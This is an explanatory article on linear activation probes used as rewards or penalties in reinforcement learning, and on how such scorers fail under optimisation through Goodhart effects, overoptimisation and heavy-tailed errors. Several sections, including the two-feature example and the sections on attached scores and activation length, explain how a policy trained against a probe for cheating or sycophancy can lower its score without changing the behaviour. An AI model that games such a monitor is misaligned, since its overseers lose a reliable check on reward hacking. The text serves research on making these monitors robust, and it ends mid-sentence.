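# Linear probes as reward models: do they stay reliable when a policy is optimised against them?

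## What is a linear probe, and how can it serve as a reward?

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score indicating whether some behaviour, such as cheating on a task or flattering the user, is present. Researchers introduced probes to find out what information each layer of a neural network holds, and later used them to monitor deployed models. More recently, several groups have used the probe's score as a reward or penalty in reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to produce more or less of whatever the probe detects. A probe that separates honest answers from cheating ones almost perfectly on a fixed set of examples may stop measuring cheating after a few hundred steps of this training, a problem that does not arise when monitoring a fixed model.

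### Fitting a probe

A language model works on text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes, for every token, a vector of (typically) a few thousand numbers. That vector is the token's activation at that layer. If h is an activation, a linear probe computes

s(h) = w·h + b,

that is, it multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. Since w has as many entries as h, one can also think of w as a direction in the space of activations, and of the score as how far h lies along it. To fit a probe is to find w and b from examples.

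The examples come in two groups, one with the behaviour and one without, which should differ in nothing else. Such contrastive data are hard to make. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted a probe for conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, and had GPT-4o write examples with high and low stakes. The first attempts relied on particular words, so a probe fitted on them might have learned to detect those words instead of the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write messages for them second. They removed examples with middling or uncertain ratings, and used a classifier based only on which words occur to filter out those that a word like "trivial" gave away. Changing one feature and nothing else is easier in images than in text, where it is rarely possible.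 Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, needed a probe for the background of a photograph, and placed each of 64 birds on both a land and a water background.

The next step is to run the model on the examples and record the activations at one layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a layer from the middle of the model. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

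One way to choose w and b is logistic regression, which converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and treats the result as the probability that the behaviour is present. It picks the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy, the sum over all examples of −log of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a paper on detecting deception, follows a typical recipe. It first rescales every entry of the activations to mean 0 and variance 1, and it adds a penalty on large weights. Another method, the difference of means, needs no optimisation. It sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, the average activation of the group with the behaviour minus the average of the group without it.

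The two methods can find very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, compares them on the same activations. Both methods separated the two outcomes cleanly, but the cosine between their directions averaged only 0.069 across layers, so the directions were nearly perpendicular.

Two probes can sort the same examples well and still point in very different directions, because a good classifier depends on the spread within each group as well as on the gap between the groups. The Fisher discriminant, a classical linear classifier that *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses alongside the difference of means, accounts for both by making w proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance within the groups. Suppose activations have just two uncorrelated entries and the groups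 differ by 1 on average in each, but within each group the first entry has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.01. The difference of means weights both entries equally, while the discriminant weights the second a hundred times as heavily because it is much more reliable. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) argues from a related case that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth, even when the difference of means finds it. The choice of direction hardly matters for sorting the existing examples, which both probes can do, but it could matter a good deal for a reward, because training produces answers unlike any of the examples, and two directions at right angles can score those answers quite differently.

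A linear probe gives one score per token, but a reward usually needs one score per answer. The simplest ways to combine the token scores are to average them, take the largest, or use only the last. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, averaging did well and using the last token did consistently badly, probably because their probes measured the stakes of a conversation, which depend on all of it. Many recent studies instead use an attention probe, which takes a weighted average of the token scores, with weights that depend on the activations. Kramár and colleagues found that in very long texts this average can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage, so they replaced it with a maximum. They also pass the activations through a small neural network first. Attention probes and these variants are not strictly linear, so results about them should be applied to linear probes with some caution.

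Classifying examples with a probe requires a threshold on its score, usually chosen on separate validation data with attention to the false-positive rate, the share of negative examples that score above the threshold. The most common measure of a probe's quality, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUROC can still classify badly at a given threshold. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a study of lie detection, one probe had an AUROC of 0.936 at layer 40. At the benchmark's prescribed threshold, meant to give 1% false positives, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.500, no better than chance. Presumably the probe ranked the examples well but the threshold was in the wrong place. The same fitting procedure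 at layer 20 gave an AUROC of 0.109, which means that lies usually scored below honest answers, so using that probe's score as a penalty would have rewarded lying.

### How a probe differs from an ordinary reward model

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r, that is higher for better responses (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). Developers often fit one to people's choices between pairs of answers. They assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), and fit the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

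A reward model is usually a language model with a single linear layer on its final hidden state (another name for an activation) in place of the step that predicts the next token, so its last step is again w·h + b. Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) built the comparison reward model in *Q-Probe* this way, and McKenzie and colleagues built their ordinary text classifiers in much the same way.

A reward model and a probe differ in h. Training a reward model also adjusts the underlying network, so h comes to carry whatever helps to predict the labels. A probe uses the activations of a network that was not trained for this purpose, and only w and b are learned. For the probe of Li and colleagues, which uses activations with 4,096 entries, that means learning 4,097 numbers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) argue in *Features as Rewards* that this is an advantage. A very flexible reward model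 can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which fail on new data, whereas a small probe can only pick out what the network already represents. (Their own probes are attention-based, but still small.) The argument is reasonable, but the same restriction also limits what a probe can detect. If the network does not represent cheating separately from, say, terse code, no choice of w can separate them.

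### Choosing among answers

The easiest way to use a scorer leaves the model unchanged. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring. The Q-Probe method of Li and colleagues is a softer version of this, and the simplest case of a linear probe used as a reward. The model draws k answers, the probe computes a score Q for each from the model's activation on that answer, and one answer is sampled with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). As β increases, the choice goes from almost always the highest-scoring answer to nearly uniform among the k answers.

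Li and colleagues prove what happens as k grows. Let p₀(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a by itself. Among very many samples, a takes up a share p₀(a), and the lottery multiplies that share by exp(Q(a)/β), so the final distribution tends to

π*(a) = p₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This turns out to be exactly the distribution π that maximises

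E_π[Q] − β KL(π‖p₀),

the average probe score minus a charge for moving away from the original model. The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over answers from π, of log(π/p₀). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π favours answers that the original model would seldom give. The proof takes one line: the whole expression equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), which is largest when π is π*.

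Suppose one answer in ten scores 1 and the others score 0. With β = 0.5, the share of high-scoring answers rises from 10% to about 45%, and with β = 0.1 it rises to more than 99.9%. So selecting answers by probe score already optimises against the probe, and a smaller β makes that optimisation stronger.

In the experiments, Code-LLaMA-7B alone wrote correct programs for short programming problems 29% of the time. A linear probe fitted by cross-entropy to predict whether a program passes its tests raised that to 40% with 48 samples per problem. A reward model with a fine-tuned network reached 34%, but Li and colleagues took its highest-scoring sample instead of using the lottery, so the results are not quite comparable. The best linear probe reached 46%. It was trained with a different objective, which directly favours picking the better of several answers to the same problem.

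As k increased, the probe with the comparative objective kept improving, while those fitted to predict success got slightly worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the predictive probes used much of their capacity to distinguish hard problems from easy ones. That helps predict success but doesn't help choose between two answers to the same problem.

### Training the policy

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead of filtering its output. The model in training is the policy. At each step it writes answers to a batch of prompts, a scorer assigns each answer a reward, and an update makes answers with high rewards more probable. The rule behind the update is the policy gradient, which moves the weights along the average of

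A ∇ log π(y|x),

where y is an answer to prompt x, ∇ log π(y|x) is the change of weights that would raise the probability of y fastest, and the advantage A measures how much better y did than expected. Nothing in this rule depends on how the reward came about. A unit test will do, and so will a probe.

Many of the studies on probe rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Wong, Engels and Nanda, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026). An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the standard version, every token of the answer receives that same advantage (*ProbePO*, 2026). A KL penalty usually keeps the policy near the starting model, as the β term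 above does.

For example, suppose the policy writes four programs. Two pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and two fail and get 0, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Now suppose the first program passed by tampering with the tests. A probe for cheating gives it 0.9 and the others 0.1, and training subtracts the probe's score from the reward. The totals become 0.1, 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1, and the advantages become about −0.24, 1.70, −0.73 and −0.73. The update now makes the cheating program less probable and pushes more strongly than before towards the program that passed honestly.

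Because rewards are compared within groups, adding a constant to every score or doubling every score has no effect when the average of s(h) over tokens is the whole reward. Only the direction of w matters, not its length or the value of b, at least if σ isn't applied to the score first. Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Anything the probe detects about the prompt rather than the answer also cancels if it raises all scores in the group equally. A probe could therefore have a high AUROC across many prompts largely because of such differences between prompts, and contribute little to training.

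### Where the score enters

A probe can also supply the entire reward, rather than only select among finished answers. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe on a frozen copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in this way. For each criterion in a marking scheme, the probe estimates the probability that an answer meets it. The reward is the weighted total of these probabilities.

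Where the task already has a reward, the probe's score more often comes off it as a penalty. *hacktrace* (2026), which uses an attention-based probe for cheating in code, writes this as R − λψ, with R for the task reward, ψ for the probe's score and λ for the weight of the penalty. Wong and colleagues, whose probe is also attention-based, compared a penalty in proportion to the score with a fixed penalty for every answer above a threshold. They tried screening too, which drops flagged answers from the training batch altogether. A penalty makes a flagged answer less probable, whereas screening merely keeps the policy from learning anything from it. (A probe can also forecast the reward, as the linear one in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) does. It then helps to compute the advantage and is not itself what the policy maximises.)

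The probe's score can also be a term in the loss, the quantity that training lowers by following its gradient. Fel and colleagues write the general form of this loss as the task's loss plus λ times a measure of the unwanted behaviour. How this differs from a penalty on the reward depends on which model's activations the probe scores.

The reader model is the model that supplies the activations. It may be the current policy, which already computes them as it writes the answer, though they change with every update. It may also be a frozen copy of the starting model, which has to process each answer again, or a different model altogether, as in the work of Xie and colleagues. When the reader is the current policy, the score can be detached or attached. A detached score serves only as a reward number, with no gradient passing through the probe into the policy. An attached score lets gradients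 flow back through the probe, so an update can lower a text's score by changing the activations directly, without making the text less likely. Fel and colleagues add that detaching the score does not freeze the reader, whose activations still shift as its weights change.

### Why anyone wants such a reward

The main reason to use a probe is that it takes little compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about six orders of magnitude less compute than monitors built from whole language models, and Kramár and colleagues put the saving at more than 10,000 times. Both figures are for attention-based probes, and both assume that the activations come from a model that is already running. The saving is smaller with a separate or frozen reader, because some network has to process every answer a second time, but it can still be large. Prasad and colleagues, who trained a model to hallucinate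 less with a frozen reader, spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost $344,064. Xie and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its verdicts took 10.7 times as long to judge as the linear probe.

Probe rewards are also dense, because a probe gives every answer a graded score and can score each token too. A unit test gives only a pass or a fail at the end, so if every answer in a group fails, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

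Researchers also hope that activations reveal what is hard to judge from the text, or what the model represents but cannot put into words. Xie and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for a linear probe. When Qwen3-1.7B gave written verdicts on science answers, its agreement with GPT-4o was 0.443 in macro-F1, which counts met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 1. A linear probe on the same model's activations reached 0.835. The probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels and the prompted model was not, so the fairer comparison is with a version of Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned on GPT-4o's verdicts, which reached 0.708. But all three scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts, which may be wrong. A probe fitted to those verdicts can inherit their systematic mistakes, and a policy trained on the probe's score would then be rewarded for repeating them.

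## Why can an accurate classifier be a poor reward?

Even a probe fitted to flawless labels can fail as a reward. Accuracy and AUROC describe how a probe scores a fixed set of examples, whereas optimisation keeps shifting the answers towards those the probe scores highly. Suppose a probe scores honesty, and one answer in 10,000 is dishonest but has an odd phrasing that makes the probe score it at least 1 higher than any answer without that phrasing. If half of all answers are dishonest, this mistake lowers the AUROC by at most 0.0002, and a test set of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no such answer. But under Q-Probe's selection rule with β = 0.1, a lead of 1 in score multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so the oddly phrased answers would make up at least 69% of the output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that this can happen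 without the policy representing the scorer's weakness, because keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough.

### Goodhart's law and its forms

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a pattern in past data tends to break down once policymakers try to use it to steer the economy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

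The mildest is selection on noise, or regressional Goodhart. Let the score be U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is an independent error. Picking answers with a high U picks good answers and also lucky ones. If V and X are normally distributed, the expected quality at a given score, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives it, is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

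When the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the quality, 80% of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. By itself, this mechanism wastes effort but never makes quality fall as the score rises. Quality did eventually fall in that paper's experiments, so the fall must have had another cause. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests correcting for the error with Bayes' rule, which amounts to discounting high scores. This corrects the forecast of quality, but it changes which answer ranks first only if some answers' scores are noisier than others'.

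Extrapolation, or extremal Goodhart, can make results worse than they were before optimisation. A probe's weights are fitted to examples from a limited range of activations, but its score keeps the same slope outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a low-degree polynomial that fits well only where the higher-order terms are small, and a linear probe is a polynomial of degree one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model will keep scoring them higher past the length at which they stop improving. The network may also behave differently on unusual text, which can make the probe's score inaccurate.

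Causal Goodhart occurs when a classifier relies on features that merely accompany the behaviour. For example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the longer answers a model already writes are better on average. But during training, a policy can learn to write longer answers that contain no more information, and then length no longer predicts quality. Contrastive data make this failure more likely because their two groups seldom differ only in the behaviour.

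Finally, adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that deliberately works against the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its models as too weak to do this, and warns against extrapolating its results to models strong enough to do so.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose an activation has two entries. Behaviour measures how far an answer agrees with a user's mistake, and style measures how many compliments the answer contains. In the contrastive data, the flattering answers average (1, 1) and the honest ones average (−1, −1). Within each group, the entries are normally distributed and uncorrelated, with variance 1 for behaviour and 0.25 for style.

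The best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which here is (2/1, 2/0.25), a ratio of 1:4. Its AUROC is the probability that a random flattering answer scores higher than a random honest one. The difference between their scores is normal with mean w·(μ₁ − μ₀) and variance 2wᵀΣw. For weights (1, 4), the mean and variance are both 10, so the AUROC is Φ(10/√10) = Φ(3.16) ≈ 0.999, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difference-of-means classifier has weights (1, 1), so the mean is 4 and the variance is 2.5, which gives an AUROC of Φ(2.53) ≈ 0.994.

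| Weights on behaviour and style | AUROC | Change in behaviour and style per unit step along the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (best classifier) | 0.999 | 0.24 and 0.97 |
| 0 and 1 (style only) | 0.998 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 and 1 (difference of means) | 0.994 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 0 (behaviour only) | 0.921 | 1 and 0 |

The probe that measures exactly the intended behaviour has the lowest AUROC of the four. A probe that ignores the behaviour ranks second, because style is a more reliable sign of which group an answer came from.

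Suppose training subtracts the probe's score from the reward. With weights (1, 4), a typical flattering answer scores 5 and a typical honest one scores −5. The smallest change that lowers the score from 5 to −5 moves the answer from (1, 1) to about (0.41, −1.35). The answer now scores the same as a typical honest one, but it still goes along with the user's mistake and has only dropped the compliments. With the difference of means, the smallest change that gives a typical flattering answer a typical honest score ends at (−1, −1), the average of the honest answers.

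The difference of means is also wrong here, because it puts half its weight on compliments. No fitting method could do better from these labels alone, because they don't indicate which of the two entries is the behaviour. If the honest answers contained as many compliments as the flattering ones, the group means would differ only in the first entry, and both methods would give weights of (1, 0).

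The table assumes that the policy can move equally easily in every direction. That may be roughly right when gradients flow through the probe and change the activations directly, but it is wrong for selection among texts, where a move is harder if the answers it needs are rarer. If the activations within one group are normal with covariance Σ, reweighting the answers by exp(w·h/β) leaves the covariance unchanged and shifts the mean by Σw/β, or by −Σw/β for a penalty. For the best classifier, Σw is (1, 1), so behaviour and style now move by equal amounts. For the difference of means it is (1, 0.25), so mostly behaviour changes. Style varies little from answer to answer, so there are few answers with extreme style to choose from.

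The best classifier is still the less efficient reward. The shift produces a KL divergence of wᵀΣw/(2β²) nats. At 2.5 nats, selecting with the best classifier moves behaviour by 1, while selecting with the difference of means moves it by 2. The milder outcome also depends on the policy's answers having the same spread as the contrastive examples. If the examples were unusually uniform in style and the policy's answers have a variance of 1 in both entries, the best classifier shifts the answers by (1, 4)/β, which is again mostly a change in style.

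### Detecting a behaviour and changing it

In real networks too, the direction along which a concept is easiest to read can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Fel and colleagues call the first a filter and the second a pattern. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) introduced this distinction in brain imaging. If a concept moves activations along a direction v and varies independently of everything else, the difference of means recovers v, while a least-squares probe finds Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. The two point the same way if the activations vary equally in all directions.

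A filter can put weight on an entry that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose the groups differ only in the first of two entries, and the noise in the two has equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The best classifier's weights are then in the ratio 1 to −0.8, because subtracting the second entry cancels some of the noise in the first. This improves detection, but a policy that could change the second entry alone could raise its score without changing its behaviour. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes the general problem that weights chosen to maximise the separation of two classes easily pick up noise and unrelated features.

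In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared linear directions in image classifiers with a feature's true effect on the activations. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and used synthetic birds with exchangeable parts. They had each image with and without the added feature, so they knew how the feature changed the activations. At all 13 convolutional layers and in all three datasets, a linear classifier separated the images better than the difference of means, but its direction was further from the true change. Rescaling the activations before fitting the classifier improved its direction but did not close the gap.

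Fel and colleagues tested whether this matters for training, also with images. They penalised a bird classifier for relying on the background, which matched the type of bird perfectly in the training data, and then measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. The Fisher discriminant detected the background best but gave the worse training signal. Worst-case accuracy was only about 61% to 63% when the penalty used it, compared with above 94% for the difference of means. This supports the argument only by analogy, because the experiment penalised what a classifier relies on and did not use a reward in reinforcement learning.

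The model itself may also use a different direction from the probe's. Suppose the later layers compute some output as u·h. Changing the behaviour by one unit along v then changes that output by u·v, regardless of the probe's w. Researchers test a direction's influence by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Fel and colleagues compared three difference-of-means directions for sycophancy, defined here as the tendency to change an answer after a user objects. Steering with the best direction could move the share of changed answers anywhere from 90% down to 0%, while a random direction lowered it only to 43%. The best direction came from replies that explicitly stated agreement or disagreement, so the choice of examples mattered even though the fitting method stayed the same.

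This influence is crucial for an attached score, because an update that lowers the score by moving activations along w changes the output only if u·w is not zero. It matters less for a detached score, because the probe only has to measure the answers correctly, and it could do so with a direction the model never uses.

### How high can the score go?

A linear score has no ceiling of its own. If the activation doubles, so does w·h, which can be as large as ‖w‖‖h‖, the product of the two vectors' lengths. When the reader is the current policy, training could therefore raise the score simply by making activations longer, with no change in what the text says. (Whether their length does grow in practice is an empirical matter.)

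Many language models rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer uses it but carry the unscaled version forward from layer to layer, so how far the score can rise depends on which version the probe reads. If the probe reads a rescaled activation with d entries whose squares average 1, then ‖h‖ = √d and the score cannot exceed ‖w‖√d + b. Because the length is fixed, the activation has to turn towards w to raise the score. With 4,096 entries and a w of length 1, the limit on w·h is 64, while a typical activation unrelated to w gives a w·h of about 1 in size. This leaves plenty of room for scores far outside the range in the examples.

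Converting the score to a probability with σ keeps it between 0 and 1, but under GRPO the push towards higher scores stays about as strong. Suppose four answers have raw scores of 7, 8, 9 and 10. After σ they differ by less than 0.001. GRPO then divides by their standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the advantages are about −1.6, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. Differences between high scores lose much of their influence only when the probe's score is added to another reward that varies more.

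With a frozen reader, the policy can no longer change the activations behind a given text. It can only choose the text, so it can reach only activations that some text produces in the frozen model. In the two-feature example, if every text that dropped the compliments also corrected the mistake, no text would produce the activation (0.41, −1.35), and the policy could not exploit it. A maximum length also makes the number of texts finite, so the score has a highest value. That number can still be enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the number of possible token sequences in its experiments at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰.

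### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues find that whether a KL penalty is enough to keep an imperfect reward safe depends on how often extreme errors occur. They again write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with a power law. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

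If the reward U of the starting model's answers is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting model below ε. We can construct one by raising the total probability of answers that score above a threshold t to c/t. This raises the average reward by at least about c, and the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/P(U > t)), which goes to zero as t grows. For a power law with P(U > t) = t⁻³ and c = 1, the KL divergence is about 0.014 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 nats at t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, P(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ, it is about 1 nat however large t is.

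The proof also applies to language models because a policy generates its answer one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof does not assume that quality and error are independent. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting model cannot be noticeably better than it, however high its reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

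Under stronger assumptions, they also prove that the expected quality of the best policy grows without bound as the penalty weight β goes to zero. The assumptions are that quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and that quality has no upper limit. The two-feature example meets these conditions within each group, and behaviour did keep improving there under selection.

A probe for honesty usually concerns a yes-or-no property, so V cannot grow without limit, but the tails still matter. Suppose 10% of answers are honest, honest answers score 1 higher on average, and the errors have the same distribution for both kinds. Keeping only scores above t multiplies the odds of honesty by P(X > t − 1)/P(X > t). For a standard normal error this factor is about 17 at t = 3 and 110 at t = 5, which raises the honest share to 65% and 92%. For an exponential error with mean 1 the factor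 is always e, and the share never gets past 23%. For a power law it sinks back to 1 as t grows, and the share returns to 10%. So a light tail alone does not guarantee good results from strict selection, even with independent errors. (The theorem that Kwa and colleagues prove for such thresholds requires a tail that falls faster than any exponential.)

In the heavy-tailed case, quality falls back to its starting level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call such an outcome "weak" because further optimisation is useless, and "strong" if further optimisation does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which of the two occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies the same question without assuming independence.

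The catastrophic case is fairly easy to guard against with a probe. A score between 0 and 1 cannot be heavy-tailed. Strictly speaking, neither can any score over finitely many texts, but such a score may behave as if it were heavy-tailed over the range that training reaches. Developers can check for this by scoring a large sample of the policy's answers. Kwa and colleagues did so for two ordinary reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed except in one ambiguous case on random tokens.

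The favourable result is much harder to use, because a probe's errors are rarely independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why policies overoptimise light-tailed reward models. In their example, quality is standard normal, and the score is exact except when quality lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality and its tail is light. Yet the highest scores nearly all go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and expected quality never exceeds about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0 and direct calculation gives 1, but it stays bounded either way.) Probes that are precise on clear cases and noisy on borderline ones have errors of this sort, and such probes are not unusual.

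### Small average error, large regret

The other theoretical result doesn't depend on extreme scores. Regret is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best available policy. Suppose a prompt has finitely many possible answers, and the true reward R and the probe's score R̂ both lie between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average of |R̂ − R| over the test data. If every possible answer has probability at least d in the test data, then choosing the answer with the highest R̂ gives a regret of at most ε/d. This is because the regret is at most the sum of the probe's errors on the chosen answer and the best answer, and each error has a weight of at least d in ε.

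Keeping a probe's average error below a small enough limit ε guarantees a small regret, but this guarantee is nearly useless for text. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and ε would have to be even smaller. For any fixed ε above zero, a probe can have an average error below ε and a regret close to 1 if it gives the top score to one worthless answer that is rare enough in the test data, even if it scores every other answer correctly.

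A KL penalty helps to a limited extent. Under the optimal policy for a penalty of weight β, no answer becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the starting model, because the score has a range of only 1. If the test data come from the starting model, the probe's average error under the trained policy is at most e^(1/β) · ε. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.027 for β = 1 and 0.074 for β = 0.5. For β = 0.1, the factor is 22,000, which is too large for the bound to be useful. The bound also fails if the score is unbounded, or if the test data are constructed examples that leave out whole classes of answers the policy could give.

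Large errors don't always lead to regret, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which policy scores highest. Wahi shows that distance from the starting model doesn't reliably predict regret either, since a small change to the policy can concentrate on outputs the scorer misjudges, while a much larger one may favour outputs it scores accurately.

If a probe misjudges only one answer, training may never reach it. But a linear probe's mistakes are rarely limited to one answer. In the two-feature example, the penalty falls a little with each compliment the policy leaves out, so training can move gradually towards the error from answers the policy already gives.

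## What happens when policies are optimised against other learned scorers?

Researchers know much more about optimising against ordinary reward models than about optimising against probes. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. Overoptimisation is training so far that raising the proxy reward no longer improves the true outcome. Detecting it requires measuring the true outcome, but asking people to judge hundreds of thousands of answers is too expensive.

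Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding experiment on the subject, by using a large reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. A policy of 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

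### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula above, let u be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than the chosen one. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density is the formula. If answers can repeat or tie, the formula is an upper bound, which is how Wahi states it.

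Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the improvement over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score, and α and β depend on the scorer. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β). With the illustrative values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 147 samples per prompt.

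| Samples per prompt | KL divergence in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The first ten samples bring most of the benefit, and the decline after the peak is slow. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with at most 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted results with up to 60,000.

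The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-n curve does so at twice its peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the start of training. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further in KL divergence for the same change in proxy score, which makes KL divergence a poor way to compare the two methods. When plotted against the proxy score, the two methods' gold scores look similar, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

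These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, and from 30,000 samples an answer about a pothole, with a gold score slightly above the sponge's.

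Wahi cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which optimising against an imperfect scorer can make true quality rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the scorer's errors lie.

### Scorer size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted all proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. Policy size mattered less. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

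More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement, whereas training on 8,000 different ones did. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two scorers with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. This would support choosing a probe by its held-out performance. However, their held-out comparisons came from the policy they then optimised, and most contrastive data does not come from the policy being optimised.

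The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a KL penalty, so adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

They also calculate what might happen if developers collected fresh labels and retrained the scorer during training. If the coefficients stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score rises by βd log k, which offsets part of the loss from the β term. The calculation relies on simplifying assumptions, and they did not test it.

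They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

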